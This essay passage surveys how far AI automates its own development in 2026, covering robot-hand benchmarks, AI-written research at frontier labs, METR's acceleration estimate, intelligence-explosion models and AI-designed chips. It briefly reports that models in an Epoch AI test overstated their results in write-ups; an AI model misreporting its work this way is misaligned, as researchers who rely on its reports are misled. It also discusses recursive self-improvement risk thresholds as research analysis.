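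*Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that humanoids made by the company Figure tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes that were new to them. They completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% when Figure left its data on human behaviour out of the training. Moravec would not have been surprised that experience matters this much, since he expected the simulators in his third generation of robots to require thousands of programmers and experience-gathering robots.

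His larger mistake was about how reasoning would connect to the physical world. He expected researchers to develop perception and movement step by step, much as evolution had, while the AI industry separately perfected reasoning. Researchers would then combine the two. Reasoning programs could use only small amounts of tidy information that people had prepared, so he thought they would need a robot's simulator to turn camera images into facts such as "the knife is on the countertop". He also expected ordinary computer programs to need the robots' simulators to understand language properly.

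Language models learned to reason from text and images without having a body, and engineers are now using them to control robots whose hands don't work very well yet. Moravec expected robots' hands to work well before reasoning was added.

An AI system can work on "make a smarter robot" today, at least as a design problem, because the work consists of reading, calculating, writing code and running simulations. It can't carry out "make more robots", because people still have to thread the cables and unjam the feeder. If this order holds, machines will design their successors for some time before they can build them, and people will do the physical work of building them.

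### What robot hands can do in 2026

How long that lasts depends on how good the robots' hands are, which varies widely by job. Gobano Robotics, a French start-up, ran a towel-folding robot for 18 hours in an industrial laundry. DeGeurin reports that it succeeded 99.5% of the time, at 68% of a human worker's pace. But the robot was built for this task and picked white towels from a heap all day.

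General-purpose robots do worse. *X-World* (2026) tested a new model that succeeded in 98 of 120 trials across six tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or stacking one block on another. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), which used a low-cost robot arm, every model moved a pen successfully in 70 to 95% of attempts, but none succeeded more than 10% of the time at sorting objects selectively by colour.

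Common sense is especially hard for robots when they have to act on it. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested five leading models on tasks they had no specific training for, such as picking up a partly hidden object. None succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task. Models with quite different designs also tended to fail in the same ways, so switching models would not help much.

Small failure rates add up in production. If a job takes ten steps and a robot succeeds at each one 82% of the time, as in the *X-World* trials, it will complete all ten without a failure about 14% of the time. Even at Gobano's 99.5%, a robot would complete a 200-step job without a failure only about 37% of the time. A robot that notices its mistakes and tries again can do much better, and Gobano considers this a core part of its system. Retrying works well with towels, but not when a mistake ruins the part,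 such as by cracking a circuit board.

Moravec learned how much reliability matters by watching robot companies fail. Customers would reject a robot that worked perfectly for a month and then wedged itself in a corner or rolled over somebody's foot. If the robot had worked for six months first, he wrote, they would forgive the same mistake as they would an employee's sick day.

Demonstration videos reveal little about this kind of reliability. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, points out that a video may show the one success in a hundred attempts, or a scene arranged to avoid what the robot can't do. He adds that there is no robot equivalent of ChatGPT that people can try for themselves.

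A factory may not need robots with humanlike hands, since engineers can design the work around simpler machines, as Gobano did, but this takes a lot of engineering for each job. The roboticist Rodney Brooks explains that humanoids are attractive because they could take over existing jobs without anyone changing how the work is done. To do that, they must be as good as people at handling things.

### Are the hands catching up?

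There is a good case that robots are quickly becoming more capable. In the *X-World* trials, a leading model from 2025 succeeded 54 times out of 120, compared with 98 for the new model. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a model that shows the first signs of recombining skills from different tasks to solve new ones. It got a two-armed industrial robot to fold T-shirts, although the company had no data of that robot folding anything. The robot succeeded 80% of the time. The Decoder reports that experienced human operators did about as well when they first tried the task by remote control.

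The comparison with human operators helps separate the limits of the robot's brain from those of its body. Moravec thought in 1999 that mechanical bodies were already good enough for manual work and that only the brains were missing. Here, people controlled the robot and did no better than the model. If people can usually fold a T-shirt with their own hands, much of the remaining difficulty must lie in the arms and grippers, or in the operators' lack of practice with them.

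The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from an index of robot-control benchmarks. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) found that the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in the next three months. Precision tasks showed no measurable progress for a year, then also improved sharply. The two best systems are now GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which are language models that control robots by writing code rather than models built specifically for robots.

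So the early arrival of reasoning may itself help close the gap. Language models that are better at coding usually control robots better too, but the latest jump came from GPT-6.2 Astra, which did far better than its coding scores would predict. Playground suspects that AI companies have started training their models specifically for robots, but its public results can't confirm this.

On the hardest tasks in one benchmark that uses real robots, the best language model fully completes one in ten. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. Playground calculates that if the pace since September continues for another year, the success rate will be about nine in ten, at 3 minutes and $12 per task. At the average pace of the last two years, it will be about one in four.

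The faster projection rests on only three months of data, and most of that quarter's gain came from two releases. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra raised the top score by 281 points within eight days. On Playground's scale, that multiplies the odds of beating a given rival by about five, compared with about nine for the whole quarter. More jumps may follow, but two releases are too few to establish a trend.

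The cost may also take longer to reduce than the failure rate. At $115 for half an hour, the robot's computing costs $230 an hour. In 2003, Moravec explained that nobody ran mobile robots on supercomputers because the computer time cost at least $500 an hour, while the robot could at best replace a driver worth perhaps $10 an hour. Playground's projected $12 for three minutes still comes to $240 an hour, because the projection assumes only that the models will fail less often. For the robot to be cheaper than a person, the price of computing would also have to fall. That is reasonable to expect, since it has been falling for a century, but a robot that fails one task in ten would still need somebody standing next to it.

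## AI companies handing their research to AI

An AI model's successor is software, so building it doesn't require robots. Machines have come closest to designing their own successors at AI companies.

A frontier lab, meaning a company that trains the most capable models, improves them by going round the same cycle again and again. Suppose a researcher wants a model to make fewer mistakes in long calculations:

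1. The researcher has an idea: the model might do better if it practised short calculations first.
2. An engineer writes the code that puts the short ones first.
3. They run an experiment, training one small model in the old order and one in the new order.
4. They read the result. The new order scores two points higher, which could be a real gain, luck or a bug in the test.
5. They choose the next step, which might be to try a bigger model, change the idea or drop it.

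Claude wrote 80% of the code merged at Anthropic in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. It also diagnoses faults. When training jobs started crashing by the tens of thousands after a routine upgrade, an engineer gave Claude the problem with very little explanation. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to one obscure setting and confirmed a fix, which would normally have taken two or three days.

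AI is also very good at running experiments when somebody else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program as fast as possible without failing any checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The gain depends on how inefficient the original program was, so a real training run would probably not speed up 52-fold.

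The evidence on whether AI can come up with research ideas is harder to interpret. In another project at Anthropic, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as one trained on correct answers. Two people reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents thought of every experiment themselves, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rule. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

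Choosing the next step is the hardest part to test, because nobody can rerun a project to see how a different choice would have turned out. Anthropic reviewed its researchers' sessions with Claude and found 129 moments when the researcher had chosen badly and gone off on a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

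It is unknown how often researchers take a wrong turn in an ordinary working day. If they do so at one decision in ten, a model that beats them at 64% of those decisions and 20% of the rest would beat them about 24% of the time overall. Such a model would be useful for researchers to consult but a poor replacement for them.

According to Der Spiegel (2026), a researcher named Yang does not think any of this is genuine recursive self-improvement. In Yang's view, a truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would divide up the work itself, but people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve. Yang also thinks AI is not good enough at evaluating its own results, so developers have to check its code line by line.

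Claude now reviews proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they are merged. The company calculated that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Claude's website, so other checks are still needed to find the rest.

### More code, faster progress or better ideas

Many disagreements about how far AI has automated research come from comparing different things: how much code a lab writes, how fast its models improve, and whether AI contributes good ideas. A lab can write eight times as much code without its models improving any faster, and faster improvement doesn't mean that AI contributed any good ideas.

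In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the number of lines, not their quality. In a March survey of 130 of the company's research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

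A randomized trial would be more reliable than a survey, but trials have become hard to run. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reported in February that its latest trial no longer gave a reliable signal. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and their absence probably made the measured speed-up too small. Others were running several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long they spent on each task.

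Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduced a chart showing that the median OpenAI researcher's spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. This spending indicates how much researchers use AI, but doesn't measure what they get from it.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

None of these figures shows whether the models themselves are improving faster. To find out, METR sent people to work at Anthropic, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, from August to October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free.

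The main public evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI devised the original, and Anthropic has its own version. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That is about two years of progress at the old rate in one year.

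The estimate depends heavily on how METR analysed the data. Other ways of analysing it gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier numbers may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' are. METR thought progress was about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

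According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If that share is applied to the estimate of 1.9, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI multiplied that speed by about 1.6.

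Eight times as much code, and perhaps three or four times as much output per researcher, accompanied a speed-up of perhaps 1.6 times. This is roughly what the bottleneck formula predicts, because writing code is only part of the work and the experiments still have to run.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning and have to take its word for the result, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not public, and said it wanted to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a sensible commercial reason, and also a safety reason for anyone who wants AI development to slow down.

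The redactions matter most for predicting future progress. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the coming year, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz also notes that the publicly available models could support the view that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The unreleased models make this view hard to believe, but the public can't test them.

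Anthropic's public and private reports gave different estimates of how much AI had sped up its research. In August it publicly acknowledged that AI had sped up the work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the figure just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

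The result surprised several forecasters. In the spring, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much. Mowshowitz reports that by November, Todd had extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might have almost fully automated it by the end of that year.

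This extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is like the work AI has already taken over. There is some reason to doubt that, since the index covers well-specified tasks with clear answers. Better measures may be slow to arrive. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from METR two weeks later, found that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

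### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind looked for a similar acceleration in its own work and did not find one, according to its October report, described in Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal index of capabilities had kept rising at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, did better than the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

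That 88% is compatible with Anthropic's 80%, although the two seem to conflict. If an engineer tells an agent what to build, corrects it once and merges the 500 lines it wrote, AI has written all of the code, but the change still needed a person.

AI may also have made a difference even if the trend stayed steady. Research tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas, so a lab may need more and more help to keep improving at the same rate. If DeepMind's engineers had lost their coding agents, progress might have slowed. METR's comparison with past progress has the same limitation, because it can detect only help beyond what was needed to stay on trend.

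A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, gave a different account. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that in an interview that appeared on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, in the loose sense of AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. The situation may have changed since October, or the report and the interview may have been about different things. The October report at least gives numbers, so it deserves more weight on how much progress had sped up by then.

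### Testing the ideas

AI can now carry out experiments. To test whether it can also think of worthwhile ones, a researcher needs a problem that people have already solved but whose solution the AI has not seen.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently come up with, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups also overstated the results, a serious fault in a system that is supposed to decide which results to build on. Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the problem. They already knew about the human method, so their results can't show whether they would have thought of it.

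In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. The researchers who wrote the two papers graded the agents' work and rejected both pieces.

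Two papers and one training method are a small sample, six days is short for a research project, and AI companies have released stronger models since. But the failures fit a pattern in which agents do worse without a clear score. Claude's agents reached 97% on a problem that came with one, while agents did badly here, where somebody had to judge whether an answer was interesting and convincing.

Most attempts at self-improvement avoid that kind of judgement. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) surveyed 45 self-improving systems and reports that 69% of them improve against something a machine can check, such as a set of software tests or an answer key. It concludes that self-improvement is limited by how results can be verified, whatever the subject.

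Anthropic thinks AI progress may depend less on original ideas than people suppose. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, and fix it. Anthropic's model Claude is already good at that. If this is right, AI could speed up a lab's research a great deal without having any original ideas.

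An AI company would still need its researchers if they alone could supply the occasional new idea or judge which results to trust. DeepMind, Epoch AI, and Kirgis and colleagues all found that people were doing necessary work even though the rest had become faster, and METR's estimate of a doubling is compatible with that.

### Five levels of self-improvement

In *The Last AI Built by Humans* (September 2026), Duan and colleagues proposed a scale for measuring progress toward an AI that can create its own successors, so that people would never need to build another. The scale has five levels, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* People still lead development at the lower levels, while systems at the higher levels are increasingly able to find their own weaknesses. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) summarizes the progression as a shift from carrying out improvements to improving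 the improvement process.

In the example of the long calculations, a system near the bottom of the scale would rewrite the training program as an engineer instructed. A more advanced one would detect, without being told, that the model gets long calculations wrong, and suggest practising short ones first. A system at the top would develop a better method of finding such weaknesses and remedies, and its successor would start with that method. Anthropic's agents seem to belong somewhere in the middle, since they designed every experiment but worked to a scoring rule set by humans.

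A robot that practises picking up cups gets better at that task, but it may be no better at learning. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that also revise their method of improvement. To test whether a revision has worked, researchers could start the old and new methods from the same robot and see which gets further. If each method starts from its own robot, the new one may get further only because its robot was better to begin with.

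*Compile Once, Run Cheap* illustrates the difference. In its experiments, a language model wrote control programs for simulated robots, and the programs then ran without the model. Seven programs passed an exam, covering four of the seven tasks. They cost about $55 each, including failed attempts, and succeeded 98.7% of the time on new arrangements of objects. Revising an old program worked better than starting from scratch in every controlled comparison. The programs improved from one version to the next, and the improvements cost little to reuse, but the paper does not claim that the language model got better at writing them.

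Autonomy also doesn't guarantee progress. A lab could hand the entire cycle to AI, reach the top of the scale, and find that each model was only slightly better than the last. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the related point that more AI participation in research doesn't by itself show sustained improvement, which requires improvements to arrive faster than the problems get harder.

### The software feedback model

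Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, has tried to estimate whether they would. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, imagine that AI has taken over all the research and that the number of chips stays fixed. Progress can then come only from software efficiency, meaning how much useful work the same chips can do. The loop goes like this:

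1. AI researchers find improvements that double software efficiency.
2. The same chips can now run twice as many AI researchers.
3. Research goes twice as fast, but the next doubling takes more research, because the easiest improvements have gone.

The outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total amount of research done so far doubles. If r is 1, the next doubling in efficiency takes twice as much research, but there are twice as many researchers to do it, so it takes as long as the last one. The doublings speed up if r is more than 1 and slow down if it is less.

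If r stays constant, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times more efficient.

| r | Time for the fifth doubling | Total time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 64 years | about 18,000 years |
| 0.7 | 3.3 years | 53 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
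| 1.2 | 7.6 months | 6.3 years |
| 3.6 | 1.6 months | 2.5 years |

Researchers estimate r from history. If the total research effort in some field doubled three times while its software became sixteen times more efficient (four doublings), r was about 1.3. Both numbers are hard to measure. Nobody knows exactly how many people worked on a problem, or how much more to count a brilliant researcher than an average one.

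In a later Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated that r would be between 0.4 and 3.6 when AI first takes over the research, with a median of 1.2. As the table shows, this range includes both an explosion and near-stagnation. They also expected r to fall as software approached its physical limits, so the doublings would eventually stop getting faster. Overall, they guessed there was a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

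At the median r of 1.2, the explosion is rather slow. If the first doubling takes a year, a thousandfold improvement takes a little over six years, instead of the ten it would take at a constant one doubling a year. Faster scenarios get most of their extra speed from a higher r, or from assuming that full automation makes the first doubling take much less than a year. Davidson and Houlden did expect an initial jump in speed when AI took over.

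METR's findings do not show whether r is above or below 1. Anthropic was adding computing power during the period METR studied, and its people were still choosing much of the research. Under those conditions, a lab can speed up for a while in either case. The model applies only once AI can do every step, including judging results, and the tests of open-ended research suggest that it cannot do so yet.

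### Experiments need computing power

The model also leaves out the chips needed to run experiments. In the example of the long calculations, somebody had to train two AI models to find out whether the idea worked. A million AI researchers sharing a thousand chips would spend most of their time waiting to use them.

This also makes the historical estimates of r suspect. Labs were buying many more chips for experiments while they hired more researchers, so some of the progress that the estimates attribute to extra research effort may have come from extra experiments. If each contributed half, and the computing power for experiments stopped growing, an r of 1.2 would in effect fall to 0.6, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating.

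How bad the problem is depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, often written σ. When σ is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, the scarce input sets a ceiling. If thinking and computing power start out equally important, and thinking then becomes unlimited while computing power stays fixed, the ceiling on the speed of research is:

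maximum speed-up = 2^(σ/(1 − σ))

With σ at 0, extra thinking doesn't speed up research at all. At 0.5, research can go at most twice as fast, and at 0.83, about 30 times as fast. The limit disappears when σ reaches 1. Small differences in σ, which is very hard to measure, therefore determine whether computing power is a minor or a severe constraint on research.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well computing power and researchers can substitute for each other. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and looked at how the labs' mix of the two changed with their relative cost. If a lab shifts heavily towards whichever has become cheaper, the two are probably good substitutes.

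The two models gave opposite answers. In the basic model, σ was about 2.6, so enough clever researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. In the second model, progress depended on how many experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest AI models, and each such experiment takes more computing power as those models grow. In that case σ was about zero, so adding AI researchers would not speed up research without more chips.

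Which of the two models is closer to the truth depends on how large an experiment has to be to be useful. Some ideas work in a small AI model and fail in a large one, as happened with the supervision method that Claude's agents found. The second model is closer if such failures are typical, because researchers must then test at full size, while the first is closer if researchers can learn most of what they need from small AI models.

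Writing for Forethought in 2025, Davidson replied to the computing-power objection by arguing that AI researchers could get more out of each chip. They could run smaller experiments, stop hopeless ones early, and catch bugs before they waste a week of training. They could also work on improvements that need little training, such as better ways of using a finished model. More efficient software would also let the same chips run more experiments of a given size.

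These are good replies to the claim that progress would stop at once, but weaker arguments for a long explosion. A lab will eventually run out of wasted experiments to cut, and if experiments have to grow with the models, the computing power saved goes into making each one bigger. The best evidence that better research decisions can replace computing power would be an AI that chose experiments better than people do. Epoch AI's two models spent thousands of dollars on experiments and recovered 15% and 2% of what people had found.

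The data are also too limited to settle the matter. They cover only four companies over eleven years, and almost all the researchers were human. They include nothing like an AI system that can think for a year before running a single experiment, and nobody knows how much the extra thinking would help.

Assuming a fixed number of chips isolates the effect of software, but labs buy more chips every year. If σ is low, AI research will still speed up, but only about as fast as factories can supply the chips, and people build and run those factories.

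## AI that designs the chips it runs on

AI can help ease the shortage of computing power by designing better chips, an idea older than language models. Moravec wrote in 1978 that computers were helping to design every new integrated circuit. He was referring to programs that turned circuit diagrams into chip patterns and others that simulated designs to look for errors. He expected these programs to improve as computers got smarter, which would let engineers build more complicated hardware.

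Designing a chip involves four kinds of work:

- **Architecture:** deciding what the chip will do and what it needs, such as how many multipliers and how much memory.
- **Logic:** writing code that describes what each part does at every tick of the chip's clock. Software then turns the code into a network of logic gates.
- **Layout:** choosing a place on the silicon for every gate and block of memory, and routing the wires between them. If a wire is too long, its signal may arrive after the next tick and the chip will give wrong answers.
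- **Verification:** checking that the design does what it should, including in situations that hardly ever come up.

*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) puts the cost of bringing a leading-edge chip to market at well over $400 million, and the time at 18 to 36 months for a team of hundreds. Design ends with tape-out, when the team sends the finished layout to be manufactured. Verification often takes more than half the budget, because engineers can't patch the circuits of a finished chip.

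### AlphaChip

Google's AlphaChip does one part of chip layout. It places the macros, which are a chip's larger components, mostly memory. Even 20 macros on a grid of 900 squares have about 10^59 possible arrangements, too many to try them all. Moravec described the same difficulty in 1976.

AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score:

1. The program divides the area into a grid.
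2. It places the macros one at a time, each in a free position.
3. Other software arranges the much smaller standard cells, which can number in the millions.
4. A formula scores the layout on the estimated length of the wires and on how crowded the wires and components are.
5. The program adjusts itself to make the choices that led to good scores more likely, and starts again.

AlphaChip gets a score only at the end of a layout, so it is hard to tell which placement was bad. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticizes AlphaChip for needing many attempts to learn. Practising on other chips helps. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that a version that had practised took 6 hours to lay out one open-source processor, while an unpractised version took 48 hours to do nearly as well.

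People had to work out what the formula should measure. In *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, Sequoia Capital's interview with AlphaChip's creators, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, Goldie recalls showing Google's chip engineers early layouts that did well on a measure of wire length from academic papers. The engineers were rather angry, because they cared about other things, such as power and timing. One of them then helped write formulas that predicted those things better.

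*Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) called the resulting layouts "superior or comparable to human experts". A 2021 paper in *Nature* made much the same claim and added that AlphaChip did in less than six hours a job that took engineers months.

Critics doubted that Google had compared AlphaChip with strong enough rivals. One obvious rival is simulated annealing, a much older method that makes random changes and keeps the ones that help. Early on, it also accepts some harmful changes to avoid getting stuck. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) tested AlphaChip against a stronger version of this method that they had built. They concluded that nobody had yet confirmed how well AlphaChip handles larger designs, or that its training method works as described. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, accused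 Google's team of questionable research practices.

Goldie and colleagues replied that the critics had tested a weakened version of their method. They said it had no practice, which they compared to judging the Go program AlphaGo by a copy that had never seen a game of Go. It also had 26 programs collecting experience instead of 512, and half as many graphics chips. They added that the critics had stopped the training too early and used older chip technology. *Nature* investigated and upheld the paper in 2024.

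The critics, Cheng and colleagues, addressed some of this in an updated version of their paper. They added more modern chip technology, tested Google's latest release and studied its published advice on practising. They also put all their data and scripts online, which makes their claims much easier to check. Google's best evidence that AlphaChip outperforms commercial software is private. In a blind test in 2020, AlphaChip beat one leading program by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1, but the licences for such programs forbid public comparisons.

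Both sides also had something to gain. Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, and Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded a company to automate chip design. Whether AlphaChip is better than the best alternative is still an open question.

Engineers decide whether an AlphaChip layout is good enough to use. Google put 10 of these layouts into one generation of its AI chip, the TPU, then 15 into the next and 25 into the one after that. A TPU has dozens of blocks, each with an engineer or team responsible for it, who also made a layout with commercial software and could choose between that and AlphaChip's. Goldie says her team showed the engineers data every week for a couple of years before they trusted it. Their caution is understandable, since they would take the blame if an odd-looking curved layout failed. So AI has laid out parts of the chips that Google uses to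 train AI, but only where a person agreed to take responsibility for the result.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaChip can only place components. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve can work on anything that people can write as code and score automatically, which includes a chip's logic, the programs that train AI and the software that runs a data centre. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop:

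1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a test that scores the result.
2. The system picks an earlier version of the program from its database, along with some other versions as inspiration.
3. A language model proposes a change.
4. The test runs the changed program and scores it.
5. The new version goes into the database with its score, and the system returns to step 2.

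Google used two of its Gemini models for step 3, a fast one to produce many ideas and a more capable one to occasionally produce better ones.

| Task | What changed | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling data centres | The rule that assigns jobs to machines | 0.7% of Google's computing power recovered |
| Training Gemini | How a large multiplication is split up | Multiplication 23% faster, training time down 1% |
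| Running AI models on graphics chips | The code for attention, a core operation | 32% faster |
| Designing a TPU | Unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit | No figure given |

The scheduling gain comes from using computing capacity that would otherwise sit idle. If one job takes all of a machine's memory, some of the machine's processors may go unused because no other job will fit. AlphaEvolve found a short formula that matches jobs to machines better. In a fleet of a million machines, recovering 0.7% of capacity is like adding 7,000 machines.

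The training result illustrates the bottleneck formula. Speeding up the multiplication by 23% shortened training by only 1%, which implies that the multiplication took up about a twentieth of the training time. Even making it instantaneous would therefore save only about 5%. Halving the training time would take about 70 separate improvements of 1%. Still, Gemini helped speed up its own training, and days of automated experiments replaced months of engineering.

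The chip result was the weakest of the four. TPU designers confirmed that the change was correct, but Google's other design software found the same saving later in the process, so the finished chip might have been no different without AlphaEvolve. Better evidence came a year later, when Google DeepMind (2026) reported that its engineers now regularly use AlphaEvolve to design TPUs, and that an efficient but very counterintuitive circuit designed by AlphaEvolve had gone into the next generation.

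Novikov and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve works better with a better language model. This completes a loop, since a better TPU can train a better Gemini, which can propose better circuits for the next TPU. But they excluded problems that need experiments by hand, because AlphaEvolve relies on a computer to score its proposals. That rules out much of the work of improving a chip factory, where engineers often have to process real wafers to learn whether a change helped.

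### Whole chips designed by agents

In 2026 several companies went from improving parts of a chip with AI to having AI agents design the whole chip. The start-up Verkor gave its agent, Design Conductor, a 219-word description of a simple processor, and the agent produced a complete layout in twelve hours without help. Krishna and colleagues estimate that the processor would be about as fast as an Intel laptop chip from 2011.

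The agent worked much as an engineer would. It wrote a proposal, reviewed it, wrote the code and compared the simulated processor step by step with a reference simulator. When the third number the processor stored was wrong, the agent traced the fault to a jump in the program. The processor was still carrying out instructions that the jump should have skipped. The agent also made mistakes that no experienced chip designer would make, such as assuming that fewer lines of code meant a shorter signal path.

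The agent needed very exact instructions. If they didn't limit the number of clock ticks per processor instruction, the agent sometimes designed a much slower processor. Krishna and colleagues therefore thought experienced human architects would remain essential.

Nobody could have manufactured this processor as it stood, because its layout follows ASAP7, a set of design rules that universities made for research and that doesn't belong to any real factory. To make the chip, somebody would have to redo the layout for a factory's own rules and check it again.

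Two months later, the architecture had become less of a problem. In *Design Conductor 2.0*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave a new version of the agent about a page of instructions and asked for a chip component that would let language models run with less memory, using a compression method Google had announced only weeks before. The agent chose the architecture itself and finished in 80 hours. As far as they knew, no such hardware had existed, so the result partly answers the suspicion that the first processor was easy because the models had seen similar designs in training.

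The design was for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after it leaves the factory. The agent ran a simulated test with a small language model, but only on a text of 64 tokens (a few sentences), because it had too few servers to run a longer one. Krishna and colleagues found that human review had become the major bottleneck, and the only remedy they suggested was for designers to think harder about what they wanted before starting.

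Other companies report similar divisions of labour. In August 2026 Architect Labs announced Redwood, a design for an AI chip that its system produced and verified in under two weeks from a specification by two human architects. Redwood already runs AI models on an FPGA. In November a start-up went further and had its agents invent a new processor architecture, called Frostbite. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports that Frostbite did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a simple conventional processor, or 3.83 times on the 15 programs that AI had not tuned for it. Both results came before anyone had made the chip.

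Other studies help show how much people still do. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents wrote all the code and did the detailed design, while a person set the goals, suggested which techniques to try, approved the work and decided when to stop. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 353 layout tasks and found that they handled the concepts much better than they used the software. Verkor's results suggest that a good system built around a model can make up for some of this weakness, at least on small designs.

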